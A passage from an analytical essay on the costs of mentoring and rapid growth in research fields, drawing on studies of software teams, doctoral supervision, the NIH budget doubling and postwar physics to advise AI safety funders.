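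In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the main analysis on ten of the projects, using four different programs to extract the data. With all four, output per person was lower in larger teams. But whether a larger team produced more in total depended on how they measured output. By their estimates, a team that doubled in size made roughly 40 per cent more commits but changed only about 5 per cent more functions, which are named blocks of code. Measured by the effort the changes required, its total output was 2 to 14 per cent lower. Only that last result looks like Brooks's law, and ten projects are too few to settle whether the law holds.

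None of these measures captures the quality of the software. Many people also make one small change to an open-source project and never return, which lowers the average without taking much of anyone's time. Companies may be different because their staff are paid to stay and work together. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of company projects by Lavazza and colleagues that mostly found no clear effect of size in either direction. To find out what people give up when they teach, one has to look at them separately.

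### What teaching cost experienced engineers

The economists Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais did this at a large American online retailer. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, in its 2026 version, uses the company's records from 2019 to 2024. The company's engineers were on average 29 years old and had been there for only 1.4 years, so many still had a lot to learn. Before anyone could add code to the company's live software, colleagues had to review it, and their written comments show how much feedback each engineer received.

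Some teams at the company's headquarters sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Which kind of team an engineer joined often depended on where there was a free desk. When the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home, the single-building teams lost more feedback than the split teams. This is what we would expect if sitting together had caused engineers to give each other more feedback.

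While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9 per cent more comments on each program (one set of changes) than those in split teams. Most of this difference disappeared when the offices closed. After allowing for differences between individuals, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3 per cent, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team did not change in this way, so it is less likely that the teams in one building had work that needed more discussion.

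New and young engineers lost the most feedback when they could no longer sit with their teams. Women also lost more than men, partly because they asked fewer colleagues for comments when they could not ask in person. Teams split by a ten-minute walk exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across the country. Fellows in remote programmes may also get less feedback, although their mentors can schedule meetings that these engineers had to arrange for themselves.

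The feedback seems to have helped people learn. The company's code-quality data begin only after the offices closed, so the evidence comes mainly from its later return-to-office orders. Once engineers had to come in three days a week, those whose teammates worked at the same site were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those with distant teammates. Such bugs occurred in about 3.5 per cent of programs. For engineers new to the company, the improvement was 2.7 points. Engineers with teammates at the same site were also less likely to write files that were soon deleted, though the estimate for new staff alone is less certain.

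Engineers who had sat with their teams before 2020 also wrote better code during the closures, when everyone received similar amounts of feedback. This suggests that their colleagues had taught them lasting skills as well as catching their mistakes.

This reduced experienced engineers' own output. Before the closures, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main software than those in split teams. That is a large difference, since engineers at the company typically wrote about two a month. The gap disappeared when the offices closed. While the offices were open, junior engineers who sat with their teams wrote as many programs as those who did not.

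The loss in output returned after the company brought people back to the office. By a broader count that covered all of the company's software, engineers aged 29 or over wrote 1.4 fewer programs a month if their teammates were at the same site, while younger engineers showed no clear loss. When Emanuel and colleagues presented the results at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home, but had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

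These figures do not measure all the work senior engineers give up to mentor. Senior engineers in split teams also taught people, so the comparison reflects only the extra teaching that came with sitting together. Some of the lost output may also have come from ordinary interruptions and conversation. Counting programs could also miss cases where a senior engineer wrote less but made better decisions after talking to colleagues.

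The company also shifted towards hiring older engineers. While its offices were open, more than half of the engineers it hired were under 29, but during the closures less than a third were. The mix of applicants may explain part of this, but the shift fits what AI safety employers told MATS, that organisations short of supervision prefer people who can already work alone.

### Who benefits when trainees leave

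A company that trains people well may lose them. During the closures, 1.2 per cent of the engineers from one-building teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9 per cent of similar engineers from split teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the engineers from one-building teams had gone, and about a sixth of those from split teams. The retailer paid for the teaching, but other employers got some of the benefit.

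For a research field, this is less of a problem. If an AI safety institute trains someone who then moves to another institute, the field still benefits from the training. But the first institute loses the researcher, so it has reason to spend less of its senior researchers' time on teaching than would be best for the field. A donor-funded fellowship programme can partly correct this, although donors cannot give mentors back their time. If the trainee leaves to build commercial products, the field loses her too.

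### Deadlines and shared products in research

The mentor's lost time is the part of Brooks's argument that applies most directly to research. A researcher who spends an afternoon finding out why a beginner's experiment failed cannot spend it on her own work. Research training also takes much longer than the month in Brooks's example. MATS heard that someone from another field might need six months or more to become useful even at running experiments.

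But most research has no release date. The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) treats training a new colleague as an investment whose return is the work that person does afterwards. A newcomer who adds nothing to a four-month project may still contribute a great deal to a field over twenty years.

Suppose a mentor gives a beginner five hours of a 40-hour week for a year, and so loses one and a half months of her own work. Suppose also that the beginner produces nothing useful that year and half as much as the mentor from then on. He then needs three months to make up for the work she lost. If only one beginner in three stays in the field, mentors lose four and a half months of work for each one who does, and he needs nine months to make up for it. If his work is also worth only a tenth of hers, he needs almost four years.

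So the cost of training depends heavily on how many people stay and how much better the mentor's research is than theirs. It may be lower than in this example, because beginners often help with a mentor's own project and many fellowships end in a paper they co-author. It may be higher where people keep leaving. Abdel-Hamid, in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, simulated a software project and found that the rates at which staff leave, arrive and learn the work could add as much as 40 to 60 per cent to its cost and duration, though this result comes from a model rather than real teams.

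Most research fields also have no single product that everyone works on. Thirty programmers who all have to coordinate with each other form 435 pairs. Thirty researchers in ten independent groups of three form only 30 pairs within the groups, and another 45 if the ten leaders all keep in touch. A field can therefore grow with far less added communication than Brooks feared. But ten groups need ten people who can each choose a good direction, and such people are hard to find. One large group needs fewer of them but more coordination. Some AI safety work does involve a shared product, such as a large collection of tests that many people use and change.

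AI safety may be closer to having a deadline than most fields are. Suppose far more capable AI systems arrive within three years, and the most important research has to be done before then. A beginner who needs four years to make up for the time a mentor spends on them would be too late to help, and the mentor would do better to work on her own research or teach someone who is nearly ready. But if the systems take fifteen years, turning the beginner away would lose most of the work that person could have done. McConnell's developers turned down help in month 9 because they thought they had only three months left. Researchers could make the same mistake for much longer if they decide every year that it is too late to train anyone.

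## How many students one supervisor can train well

A mentor who gives up some of her own work to teach still has to choose how many people to teach. Each extra trainee leaves her less time for the others, but that may be worth it if she is much better than any other mentor they could have had. It is hard to measure how much trainees gain from a better mentor separately from how much they lose by sharing her, because well-known researchers tend to have large groups and attract able students.

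Most of the evidence comes from universities, which have long records of doctoral training. It shows fairly clearly that good mentors matter, but less clearly how much sharing a supervisor with many others harms students. No large study has found a number of students beyond which training stops working.

### German mathematics after 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3 per cent. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while Hamburg and Munich lost nobody. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to measure how much doctoral students depend on their professors.

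Waldinger compared how students' careers changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed over the same years in departments that did not. His data cover 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938. The comparison is useful because the government did not choose which professors to dismiss by how well their students were doing. Comparing strong departments with weak ones would not show what professors contribute, because the most able students usually choose the strongest departments.

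He rated each professor by the articles they published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932 and by how often later authors cited those articles. A department's quality was the average of its professors' ratings. The table shows how much students gained when that average was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher.

| Outcome | Share of all students | Gain from better faculty |
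|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24.1% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | 10 percentage points |
| Wrote something that others later cited | 29.9% | 16 percentage points |

Each gain is more than half of the average, so these are large effects.

The dismissals also left fewer professors to teach the students, which could have done the damage on its own. Waldinger could separate this from the effect of losing good professors because not every department lost its best people. A department that loses weaker professors has fewer teachers but a higher average rating. The technical university in Aachen, for example, lost three of its seven professors while its average rating rose. If crowding had caused all the harm, students there should have suffered too. Waldinger said his results ruled out higher student-teacher ratios as the whole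 explanation, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010).

Waldinger's student-teacher ratio is a poor measure of doctoral supervision because it counts all the mathematics students in a department. Only about 8 per cent of them took a doctorate, and most became schoolteachers, so the ratio mainly measures how full the lectures were. He had good reason to count them all, because the quality of a department may affect how many of its students go on to a doctorate. Counting only doctoral students would therefore have mixed up the two effects he wanted to separate.

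German professors also had few doctoral students to begin with. If about 220 of them produced 690 doctorates in 16 years, each produced one every five years on average. Some must have had many more, but most probably had far fewer students than they could supervise, so the dismissals could hardly have shown where the limit was.

Some selection may also have returned after 1933. Most of the students had started university before the dismissals, but changing university was easy and common. An able student could have left Göttingen for a department that was still intact, which would make the effect of losing good professors look larger than it was.

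Waldinger concluded that governments should set up large doctoral programmes at a few strong universities. His results support sending students to strong departments, but not increasing the number of students per professor from one or two to ten.

A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same dismissals to examine the professors who stayed. Losing good colleagues in their own department did not make them less productive, although the quality of their co-authors did matter, wherever the co-authors worked. Established researchers already know people elsewhere, but students, like the new engineers at the online retailer, depend on whoever is nearby. The study also suggests that an organisation could place experienced researchers wherever the trainees are without much harm to the researchers' own work.

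### Trainees from large and small groups

Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied group size directly in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*. They linked the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom, to a database of publications, which gave them a sample of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They defined a trainee's group as everyone who had finished training under the same mentor within five years of that trainee. For each year, they compared trainees from the largest quarter of groups with those from the smallest quarter.

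A trainee counted as having survived in academia if he or she trained at least one other person in the next 25 years. This measure is close to retention in the growth formula. By the 1990s, trainees from large groups were 30 to 40 per cent less likely to survive than trainees from small ones. The gap was wider among physicists who finished in 1990, for whom Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives survival rates of 61 per cent for small groups and 33 per cent for large ones.

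Trainees from large groups who stayed went on to train more people than those who stayed from small groups, and were cited more often. When Xing and colleagues included those who left, counting them as having trained nobody, the average chemist from a large group still trained more people than the average chemist from a small one. In physics and neuroscience, the average trainee from a small group trained more.

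The published version of the study, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern at institutions of different prestige, so it is not limited to a few famous universities. This version covers about 1.5 million scientists and reports a survival gap of 38 to 48 per cent between the 1980s and 1995, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*.

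Xing and colleagues think trainees in large groups leave because they have to compete for the mentor's attention. In large groups, trainees who stayed had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who left. In small groups there was no noticeable difference, perhaps because the mentor had time for everyone. Trainees were also more likely to leave if their mentor published a lot. But a busy mentor may choose to write papers with the trainees who already look most promising, which would produce the same pattern in large groups.

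Findings summarised by preLights, a site where biologists discuss new preprints, suggest that graduate students in both very small and large laboratories tend to meet with their mentors less often, so attention does not always fall as a group grows. A professor with one student may have little reason to set up regular meetings.

### Other reasons why trainees leave large groups

Students choose their groups, so trainees in large groups may have differed from the start. Xing and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing trainees from large and small groups who had published similar amounts in their first five years and whose mentors had similar careers. Group size still predicted who would leave academia. But the data do not show what careers the students wanted. Someone who plans to work in industry may prefer a large, well-equipped laboratory, and would count as a mentoring failure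 despite getting the job they wanted.

Gaps in the records could also create a false difference between small and large groups. If a professor trained ten people, three of whom became professors, and volunteers entered only those three, she would appear to have a small group in which everyone survived. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that missing entries could distort group size, and they limited the problem by using only the three best-covered fields. They also got similar results when they defined survival as still publishing after ten years. This second measure deals with missing information about trainees' later careers, but a group with missing trainees would still look too small.

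The greater success of survivors from large groups is weak evidence that those groups teach better. If a large and a small group each trained 100 people with the same range of ability, and the weakest left first, the 33 who remained from the large group would be better on average than the 61 who remained from the small one, even if the teaching was identical.

Some people may leave because there are too few posts. In *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024) found that scientists who finished a doctorate when teams in their field were larger were less likely to win research funding or tenure, and more likely to leave academia. A field with large teams probably needs fewer leaders for each person it trains. Xing and colleagues compared people within the same discipline, but physics includes both theorists who work in pairs and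 experimenters who work in teams of hundreds. A trainee in a large team might receive excellent supervision and still leave for lack of a post.

### Mathematicians early and late in their careers

In *The role of mentorship in protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 to find out whether people who train many students produce students who also train many. To see what would happen if it made no difference who trained whom, they randomly shuffled the links between mentors and students a thousand times, keeping everyone's graduation year and number of students the same.

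Students of mentors who trained only one or two people in their career went on to train 37 per cent more people than expected from the shuffled records. Among students of mentors who trained ten or more, those from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 per cent more people than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer.

Malmgren thought that as people succeed, they become responsible for more and more others and have less time for each (Datascope Analytics, *Mentorship study published*, 2010). The paper also offers explanations based on selection. Ambitious students may seek out a rising mathematician early in their mentor's career, while less ambitious ones come later. People who trained only one or two students may have picked, or attracted, those with a gift for mentoring.

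Another reason for caution is that the study counts students over a whole career. A mathematician who trained ten students for four years each, spread evenly over forty years, had one at a time. The decline among later students may therefore be due more to the mentor's age, other duties or distance from current research than to the number of students competing for attention.

### Students of future prizewinners

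In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to measure the effect of a mentor's skill separately from that of fame. Their data cover 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched future prizewinners with scientists who had similar records before the prize, including citations, number of students and university rank. They then compared the two groups' students who had graduated before the prize. If students had chosen mentors by visible reputation, the two sets of students should have been about equally able.

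The students of future prizewinners were about five times as likely as other students to win a prize themselves. After Ma and colleagues allowed for other differences, such as how many co-authors each student had, they were still about twice as likely. Both groups had started out in jobs at similarly ranked universities. The future prizewinners' students had fewer citations for roughly ten years, then overtook the others.

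Ma and colleagues suggest that these students had learned tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem and frame a question. If so, this is some of the best large-scale evidence that mentors can pass on research taste, and the ten-year delay would explain why it is so hard to measure. But perceptive students may have noticed a quality in the future prizewinner that publication records do not show, and those students might have done well anyway. Prizewinners can also use their standing to help former students win prizes. Roberta Sinatra, one of Xing's co-authors, told Chemistry World that the study leaves out students who never published or who left science early. It may therefore show how excellent mentors help students who stay in science, but not whether they make students more likely to stay.

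In the same data, students did less well if their mentor had more students, and among students of the same mentor, those who graduated later did less well. Ma and colleagues interpret both results as signs that the mentor had less attention to give. Their method assumes that success changes smoothly as the number of students rises, so it could not have detected a sudden drop past a certain number.

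Students in the study by Ma and colleagues also did better if they had written a smaller share of their papers with the mentor, counting papers from their whole career. Xing and colleagues looked only at papers from the training period and found that writing papers with the mentor was associated with success. Both results make sense if students do best by working closely with a mentor for a few years and then moving on to problems of their own.

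### Sharing the work among several mentors

All of these studies link trainees mainly to their formal mentors. But trainees in a large group also learn from its postdoctoral researchers and from one another, so a professor with twenty trainees may personally teach only a few of them. The formal training records that Xing and colleagues used leave out this informal teaching.

Having more than one supervisor seems to help. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, and found that students with several supervisors later supervised more students themselves than those with one. Students whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to train many people, but also more likely to train none. Stronger students may find it easier to attract a second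 supervisor, so selection may explain part of the benefit of having several supervisors.

Different mentors can also do different jobs. *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success* (Setiono, Ho and Lambert, 2026) found that researchers with career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health relied on several people besides their main adviser. Research mentors were linked to publications and grants, while career help and personal support more often came from others, such as coaches or people who made introductions. The study cannot show that a wider network causes success, because everyone in it had already won a competitive award and reported their own outcomes. But it suggests that much of what a mentor provides can come from people other than senior researchers, who are scarce.

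The stage of training may also matter. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* reports that postdoctoral mentors had more influence than doctoral mentors on whether biomedical researchers stayed in academia and trained others. By the postdoctoral stage, people have usually learned the techniques and have to find their own problems. But promising researchers can also get into better postdoctoral groups, so postdoctoral mentors may get credit for ability that was already visible. If the finding is right, a field with few excellent mentors should reserve their time for partly trained researchers and let others teach beginners.

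### Where to send the next trainee

These studies are more consistent with training getting gradually worse as a mentor takes on more trainees than with a fixed limit on how many a mentor can train. A third of the physicists from large groups went on to train somebody, so their mentors had not reached the point where additional trainees gained nothing. But a gradual decline can still be steep, and it limits how many trainees a field should send to its best mentors.

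Research output seems to follow a similar pattern. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied 398 heads of British life science groups and found that larger groups published more, but doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. They calculated that funders would get more research by paying for more group leaders with small groups, unless a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student costs less than a fifth as much as a leader. This assumes that more good leaders are available to hire. Where mentors are scarce, funders have to choose between larger groups and less experienced leaders.

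The survival rates for physics give a rough idea of that choice. Suppose an excellent mentor has four trainees, 61 per cent of whom will become mentors, and six more people apply. A weaker mentor could take the six, but only 30 per cent of them, or 1.8 people on average, would become mentors. If the excellent mentor takes all ten, the result depends on how much of the gap between 61 and 33 per cent comes from crowding rather than from selection, missing records or a lack of posts.

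| Share of the gap due to crowding | Share of the ten who become mentors | Future mentors | Extra mentors from the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Half | 47% | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| All | 33% | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The group sizes and the weaker mentor's success rate are invented. With these numbers, the excellent mentor should take everyone unless crowding causes more than about two-thirds of the gap. If crowding causes the whole gap, sending the other six trainees to a mentor half as good produces twice as many new mentors from those six. Individual trainees' interests differ from the field's, because the first four would have had better odds in a group of their own.

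AI safety fellowships could measure the harm from crowding more directly. MATS has had only one to three fellows per mentor in recent years, and many of its mentors would probably accept either two fellows or four, so a lottery could decide which number each of them gets. Ma and colleagues consider it impossible to assign students to mentors at random, because a bad match could harm a career. That objection is weaker here if each fellow would have the same mentor whatever the lottery's result. The programme could compare the fellows' research at the end of the season, and some years later count how many of them supervise others.

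## What happens when money arrives faster than experienced people

If a field's funding grows faster than its supply of experienced people, the number of trainees per mentor can rise across the whole field. This happened in American physics after 1945 and in American biomedical research between 1998 and 2003, as both fields quickly took in trainees. Physics departments changed what they taught as their classes filled up, and in both fields many new researchers could not find the posts they had hoped for once funding stopped growing.

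### The cost of growing quickly

Economists usually assume that research, like the growing firms Penrose described, has convex adjustment costs, so faster growth is disproportionately expensive. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) gives the example that building five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one. In a research field, the first few newcomers can go to mentors with time to spare, but later ones must go to mentors who are already busy or to people who teach less well.

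Suppose a field wants 40 more researchers, and that the disruption in any year (mentors' lost work, poor hires, badly planned projects) costs $5,000 times the square of the number who join that year, not counting salaries.

| Newcomers per year | Years needed | Cost of disruption per year | Total cost of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| 20 | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
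| 40 | 1 | $8 million | $8 million |

Doubling the growth rate quadruples the yearly cost of disruption but halves how long it lasts, so the total cost doubles. If the field couldn't take in more than 20 newcomers a year, however, no amount of money could produce the growth in the last row.

Fast growth does more harm in some kinds of work than in others. *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (2019) examined 459 oil and gas projects and found that only 12 per cent would have cost more if the company had hurried. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. But *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates, especially if they mainly treated complex cases. Research training is probably more like the clinics, because people in both have to learn from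 how earlier cases turned out, while buying computers for a research field may be more like the oil and gas projects.

### Doubling the NIH budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of American biomedical research. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66 per cent increase after adjusting for the rising price of biomedical research.

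Publications from American biomedical laboratories kept growing at the same rate. Freeman and Van Reenen think the NIH probably got less science for its money than it would have from a slower increase, but they admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the budget doubling. Counting papers also doesn't capture any improvement in their quality, and work that began in 2002 might not have been published for several years.

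Budget growth then slowed to 3 per cent in 2004 and zero in 2007. Research costs kept rising, so the 2007 budget bought 10.9 per cent less than the 2004 budget. Scientists responded by applying for more grants. The table uses figures from Freeman and Van Reenen and covers the R01 and similar grants, which typically allow a scientist to run a laboratory.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
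| Applications from people new to these grants | 6,967 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Share that succeeded | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people with earlier grants | 13,654 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Share that succeeded | 34.8% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each grant they won. Writing the extra proposals took time from research, and the same scientists had to review one another's proposals. Universities had added to the pressure by building as if funding would keep growing. Medical schools set aside $3.2 billion for new research buildings from 1990 to 1997, and $15 billion over the next ten years.

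### Plenty of trainees and too few independent posts

Laboratories had no obvious difficulty taking people in during the doubling, although people sometimes cite it as proof that a field cannot absorb money faster than it can produce mentors. Over that period, the number of biological science postdocs (researchers who have finished a doctorate and work in somebody else's laboratory) grew by 18 per cent. The number of senior life science faculty grew by 13 per cent, and the number of people leading laboratories barely changed.

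Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned their doctorates outside the United States. American laboratories could therefore grow partly by hiring researchers already trained in other countries.

These people had too few academic posts to move into. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. In the 2000s only 20 to 30 per cent could expect an academic research post, and scientists who won their first R01 grant in 2005 were almost 43 on average. The surplus began well before the doubling. A typical professor trains several people who could fill one post. Rapid growth can hide the resulting surplus for a while, but it also adds to the number of people looking for posts later.

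The NIH case is therefore better evidence about the supply of jobs than about the supply of mentors. It does not show whether postdocs in the fuller laboratories learned less, which could be one reason publications did not speed up. The NIH also started with thousands of laboratory heads, whereas a field with 50 mentors might run out of good places for trainees much sooner.

In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2024) calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best". He points out that annual budgets pressure officials to spend the money quickly. He would prefer gradual, lasting increases and experiments on how best to award grants.

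### Higher pay and safer projects

Some of the money in a surge may go to people who would have done the research anyway. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) starts from the fact that most research spending goes on pay. The number of trained scientists cannot rise quickly, so when a government spends more, employers compete for the same people and their pay goes up. If a field spends its whole budget on salaries, and a 50 per cent increase in the budget raises salaries by 20 per cent, it can employ only 25 per cent more people.

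Goolsbee found that American government spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that the usual estimates of how effective research spending is might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research of their own.

Higher pay can help by attracting people into the field, but raising pay for experienced mentors may only move them between institutes. New money should raise pay less where employers can recruit from abroad, as the NIH's laboratories did, or from neighbouring fields, as AI safety can.

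Money can also change which projects people choose. The working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) studied scientists who won their first R01 grant either shortly before the doubling or towards its end. It compared each group with scientists who had similar publication records but no such grant. Over the next five years, both groups of winners published more than twice as many papers as the scientists they were compared with. But the later winners' advantage was 14 per cent smaller for papers, 16 per cent smaller for citations and 9 per cent smaller for a measure of novelty based on new combinations of subject keywords.

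The decline was largest among the scientists with the strongest records. Lerchenmueller argues that when grants are easier to win, strong scientists can choose safer proposals because they no longer need daring ones to stand out. However, first-time applicants' success rate was about the same in 2003 as in 1997, so it is doubtful that competition eased for the people he studied.

The comparison group also makes the result hard to interpret. Most of its members had training or career grants from the NIH and usually worked under a more senior scientist, so the surge may have helped them as well. They published somewhat more in the later period, which would shrink the winners' advantage even if the winners did nothing differently. The total number of papers could also still grow while the gain from each grant shrank, because the NIH was awarding more first grants. The number of papers from those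 grants rose strongly at the start of the doubling, then levelled off.

### Crowded physics classes after 1945

American physics grew much faster after the Second World War than biomedicine did during the NIH doubling. According to Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), annual physics doctorates doubled every 13 years between 1890 and 1941, and every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. The war had presumably held back many students, so the growth began from a low level. Even so, the number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970. The new departments needed professors, many of whom must have been recent graduates, so physics seems to have turned trainees into supervisors quickly.

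The crowding changed what students learned. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) uses quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms, as its main example. At Berkeley in the 1930s, Robert Oppenheimer taught it to about two dozen students at a time and spent nearly a fifth of his lectures on what the theory meant. By the mid-1950s, a typical first-year graduate class had 40 to 60 students, and the classes at Berkeley and MIT had more than 100. Kaiser compared lecture notes from departments of different sizes and found that where enrolment was three times as high, the share of time spent on conceptual questions was a fifth as large.

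Wartime weapons work might also have made physicists more interested in calculation than in meaning. But Lothar Nordheim, who had directed physics research at one of the atomic bomb laboratories, still devoted whole lectures to conceptual puzzles in 1950, when he had a class of a dozen at Duke University. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many students at Cornell, told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it contained "too much philosophy".

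Stanford's physics examinations also changed as classes grew. The physicists had kept notes on how each student performed in oral examinations, but they stopped as the yearly intake rose from about a dozen to more than thirty. Written examinations moved from essays to calculations, which are quicker to mark. When the intake fell to 16 in 1972, Stanford brought back essays and discussion, which made up 40 per cent of that year's problems, nearly twice their share in the previous decade. This reversal is good evidence that class size had caused much of the change.

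Kaiser denies that teaching got worse. Students in the 1950s solved problems that would have defeated leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier, but they spent less time asking what the answers meant. Professors could teach many more students because they shifted towards problem-solving, which one person can teach to a hundred.

Student numbers also affected who could become a mentor. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist whose subject was too abstract to supply thesis projects for a department with over 200 graduate students. The department chair considered his research and teaching more than adequate and thought it was too early to say whether the work would prove important. Another junior physicist was promoted early, largely because he was good at inventing problems for students.

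AI safety could drift in the same way. A mentor with ten trainees has good reason to give each of them a self-contained experiment on a language model, since it will probably yield a paper within months. She has less reason to spend those months asking, with two of them, whether the field is studying the right kinds of failure. The field would then produce many people who run experiments well but few who can choose what to study next.

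### How the physics job market collapsed

Some of the demand for physicists rested on a mistaken claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. American officials and journalists repeated it in the 1950s, taking the figure from careful reports but leaving out the reports' warnings. Kaiser shows that the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, and that the United States led in physics by two to one. Physicists helped spread the claim after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the next year Congress passed a law that paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year.

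The physicists were lobbying for their profession, but Kaiser does not accuse them of dishonesty. He compares the boom to a bubble in house prices, in which enthusiasm attracts more enthusiasm. Many reports of shortages in AI safety come from organisations that run training programmes, so a funder should also look for evidence from people with less to gain.

By the late 1960s the government was questioning whether military money for university research had been worthwhile. It ended graduate students' exemption from the draft, and in the early 1970s it cut spending on defence and education. In 1971 the American Institute of Physics's placement service had 1,053 applicants and 53 jobs, whereas until the mid-1960s it had listed more employers than applicants. Many physicists presumably found work in other ways. The number of new physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47 per cent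 by 1980.

Neither a student who started a doctorate in 1965 nor an economist advising her could have known this. An expert panel later reviewed decades of forecasts of the supply of and demand for American scientists and concluded that none had been accurate.

### When a surge is worth the waste

The case for a surge is strongest when results are worth much more now than later. Running a programme well makes little difference if its weapon or vaccine arrives a year late. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $7.5 billion in 2020 prices, according to Sampat and Gross's 2021 slides, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*. The paper of the same name argues that speed matters so much in a crisis that governments may need different methods from those that suit ordinary times.

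If the field that wanted 40 more researchers adds ten at the start of each year, it gets 100 researcher-years of work from them over four years. Adding all 40 at the start of the first year gives it 160. The extra 60 researcher-years cost $6 million in disruption, or $100,000 per researcher-year, on top of salaries. A funder who expects the next four years to be decisive might well pay that.

A middle course may be better still. Adding 20 people a year gives 140 years of work and costs $2 million more than the slowest plan, or $50,000 for each extra year of work. Going from 20 people a year to 40 adds 20 more years of work, at $200,000 each. These figures also depend on newcomers being useful as soon as they arrive. If they first need years of training, the gain shrinks or disappears.

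Research done early can also make later research more productive. The first good method for detecting deception in AI models, for example, would help everyone who later worked on the problem. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that this is an advantage of moving fast, but expect it to shrink as spending rises, until the growing disruption outweighs it. They also accept that a sudden increase would be best if most of the cost were a fixed sum that a funder paid only once, but they doubt that research is like this.

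Increases in public research spending have paid off well over long periods. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines major changes in American research budgets since the Second World War. Increases outside defence led to more doctorates in science and engineering, more researchers and, after eight to fifteen years, higher business productivity. The paper estimates returns of 140 to 210 per cent. This suggests that a surge can be well worthwhile even if it is wasteful, but the study does not compare fast increases with slow ones. The long delay before productivity rose is also discouraging for anyone who needs results within three years.

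Sometimes a field cannot choose to grow more slowly. A legislature willing to double a budget this year may lose interest by the next election, and a donor whose wealth is in one company's shares may have much less to give after the market falls. A private foundation usually has more freedom than the NIH had, because it can accept the money now and spend it over ten years.

### What a funder of a small field can do

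Much of the harm in both episodes came when growth stopped, so a funder should decide early what will happen to the people it attracts. A funder with $30 million could employ 100 researchers for two years or 40 for five, if each costs $150,000 a year. The first plan gets more people started, but all 100 will need other employers just as they become useful. The second gives 40 people time to learn to supervise others, and is better unless the important work must happen within two years.

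The funder could also save some money for a bad year. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology), a shorter version of their argument, Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a sum to each research grant for universities to save and use to support researchers when budgets level off. AI safety has particular reason to do this because it relies heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving. Biomedical scientists depended similarly on the NIH and had few alternatives when its budget shrank. If a safety funder could no longer support its researchers, AI companies might hire many of them, though not necessarily to work on safety.

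A funder that has to spend quickly can start with whatever uses the least of mentors' time. It can rapidly expand computing power, research software, and recruitment of people who already know how to do research, as the foreign-born postdocs did. Fellowships for beginners need more caution, because beginners need mentors' time now and will need research jobs later. The funder can add these fellowships in steps, and check after each step how much time mentors spend with each fellow and how many fellows find research jobs within a year.

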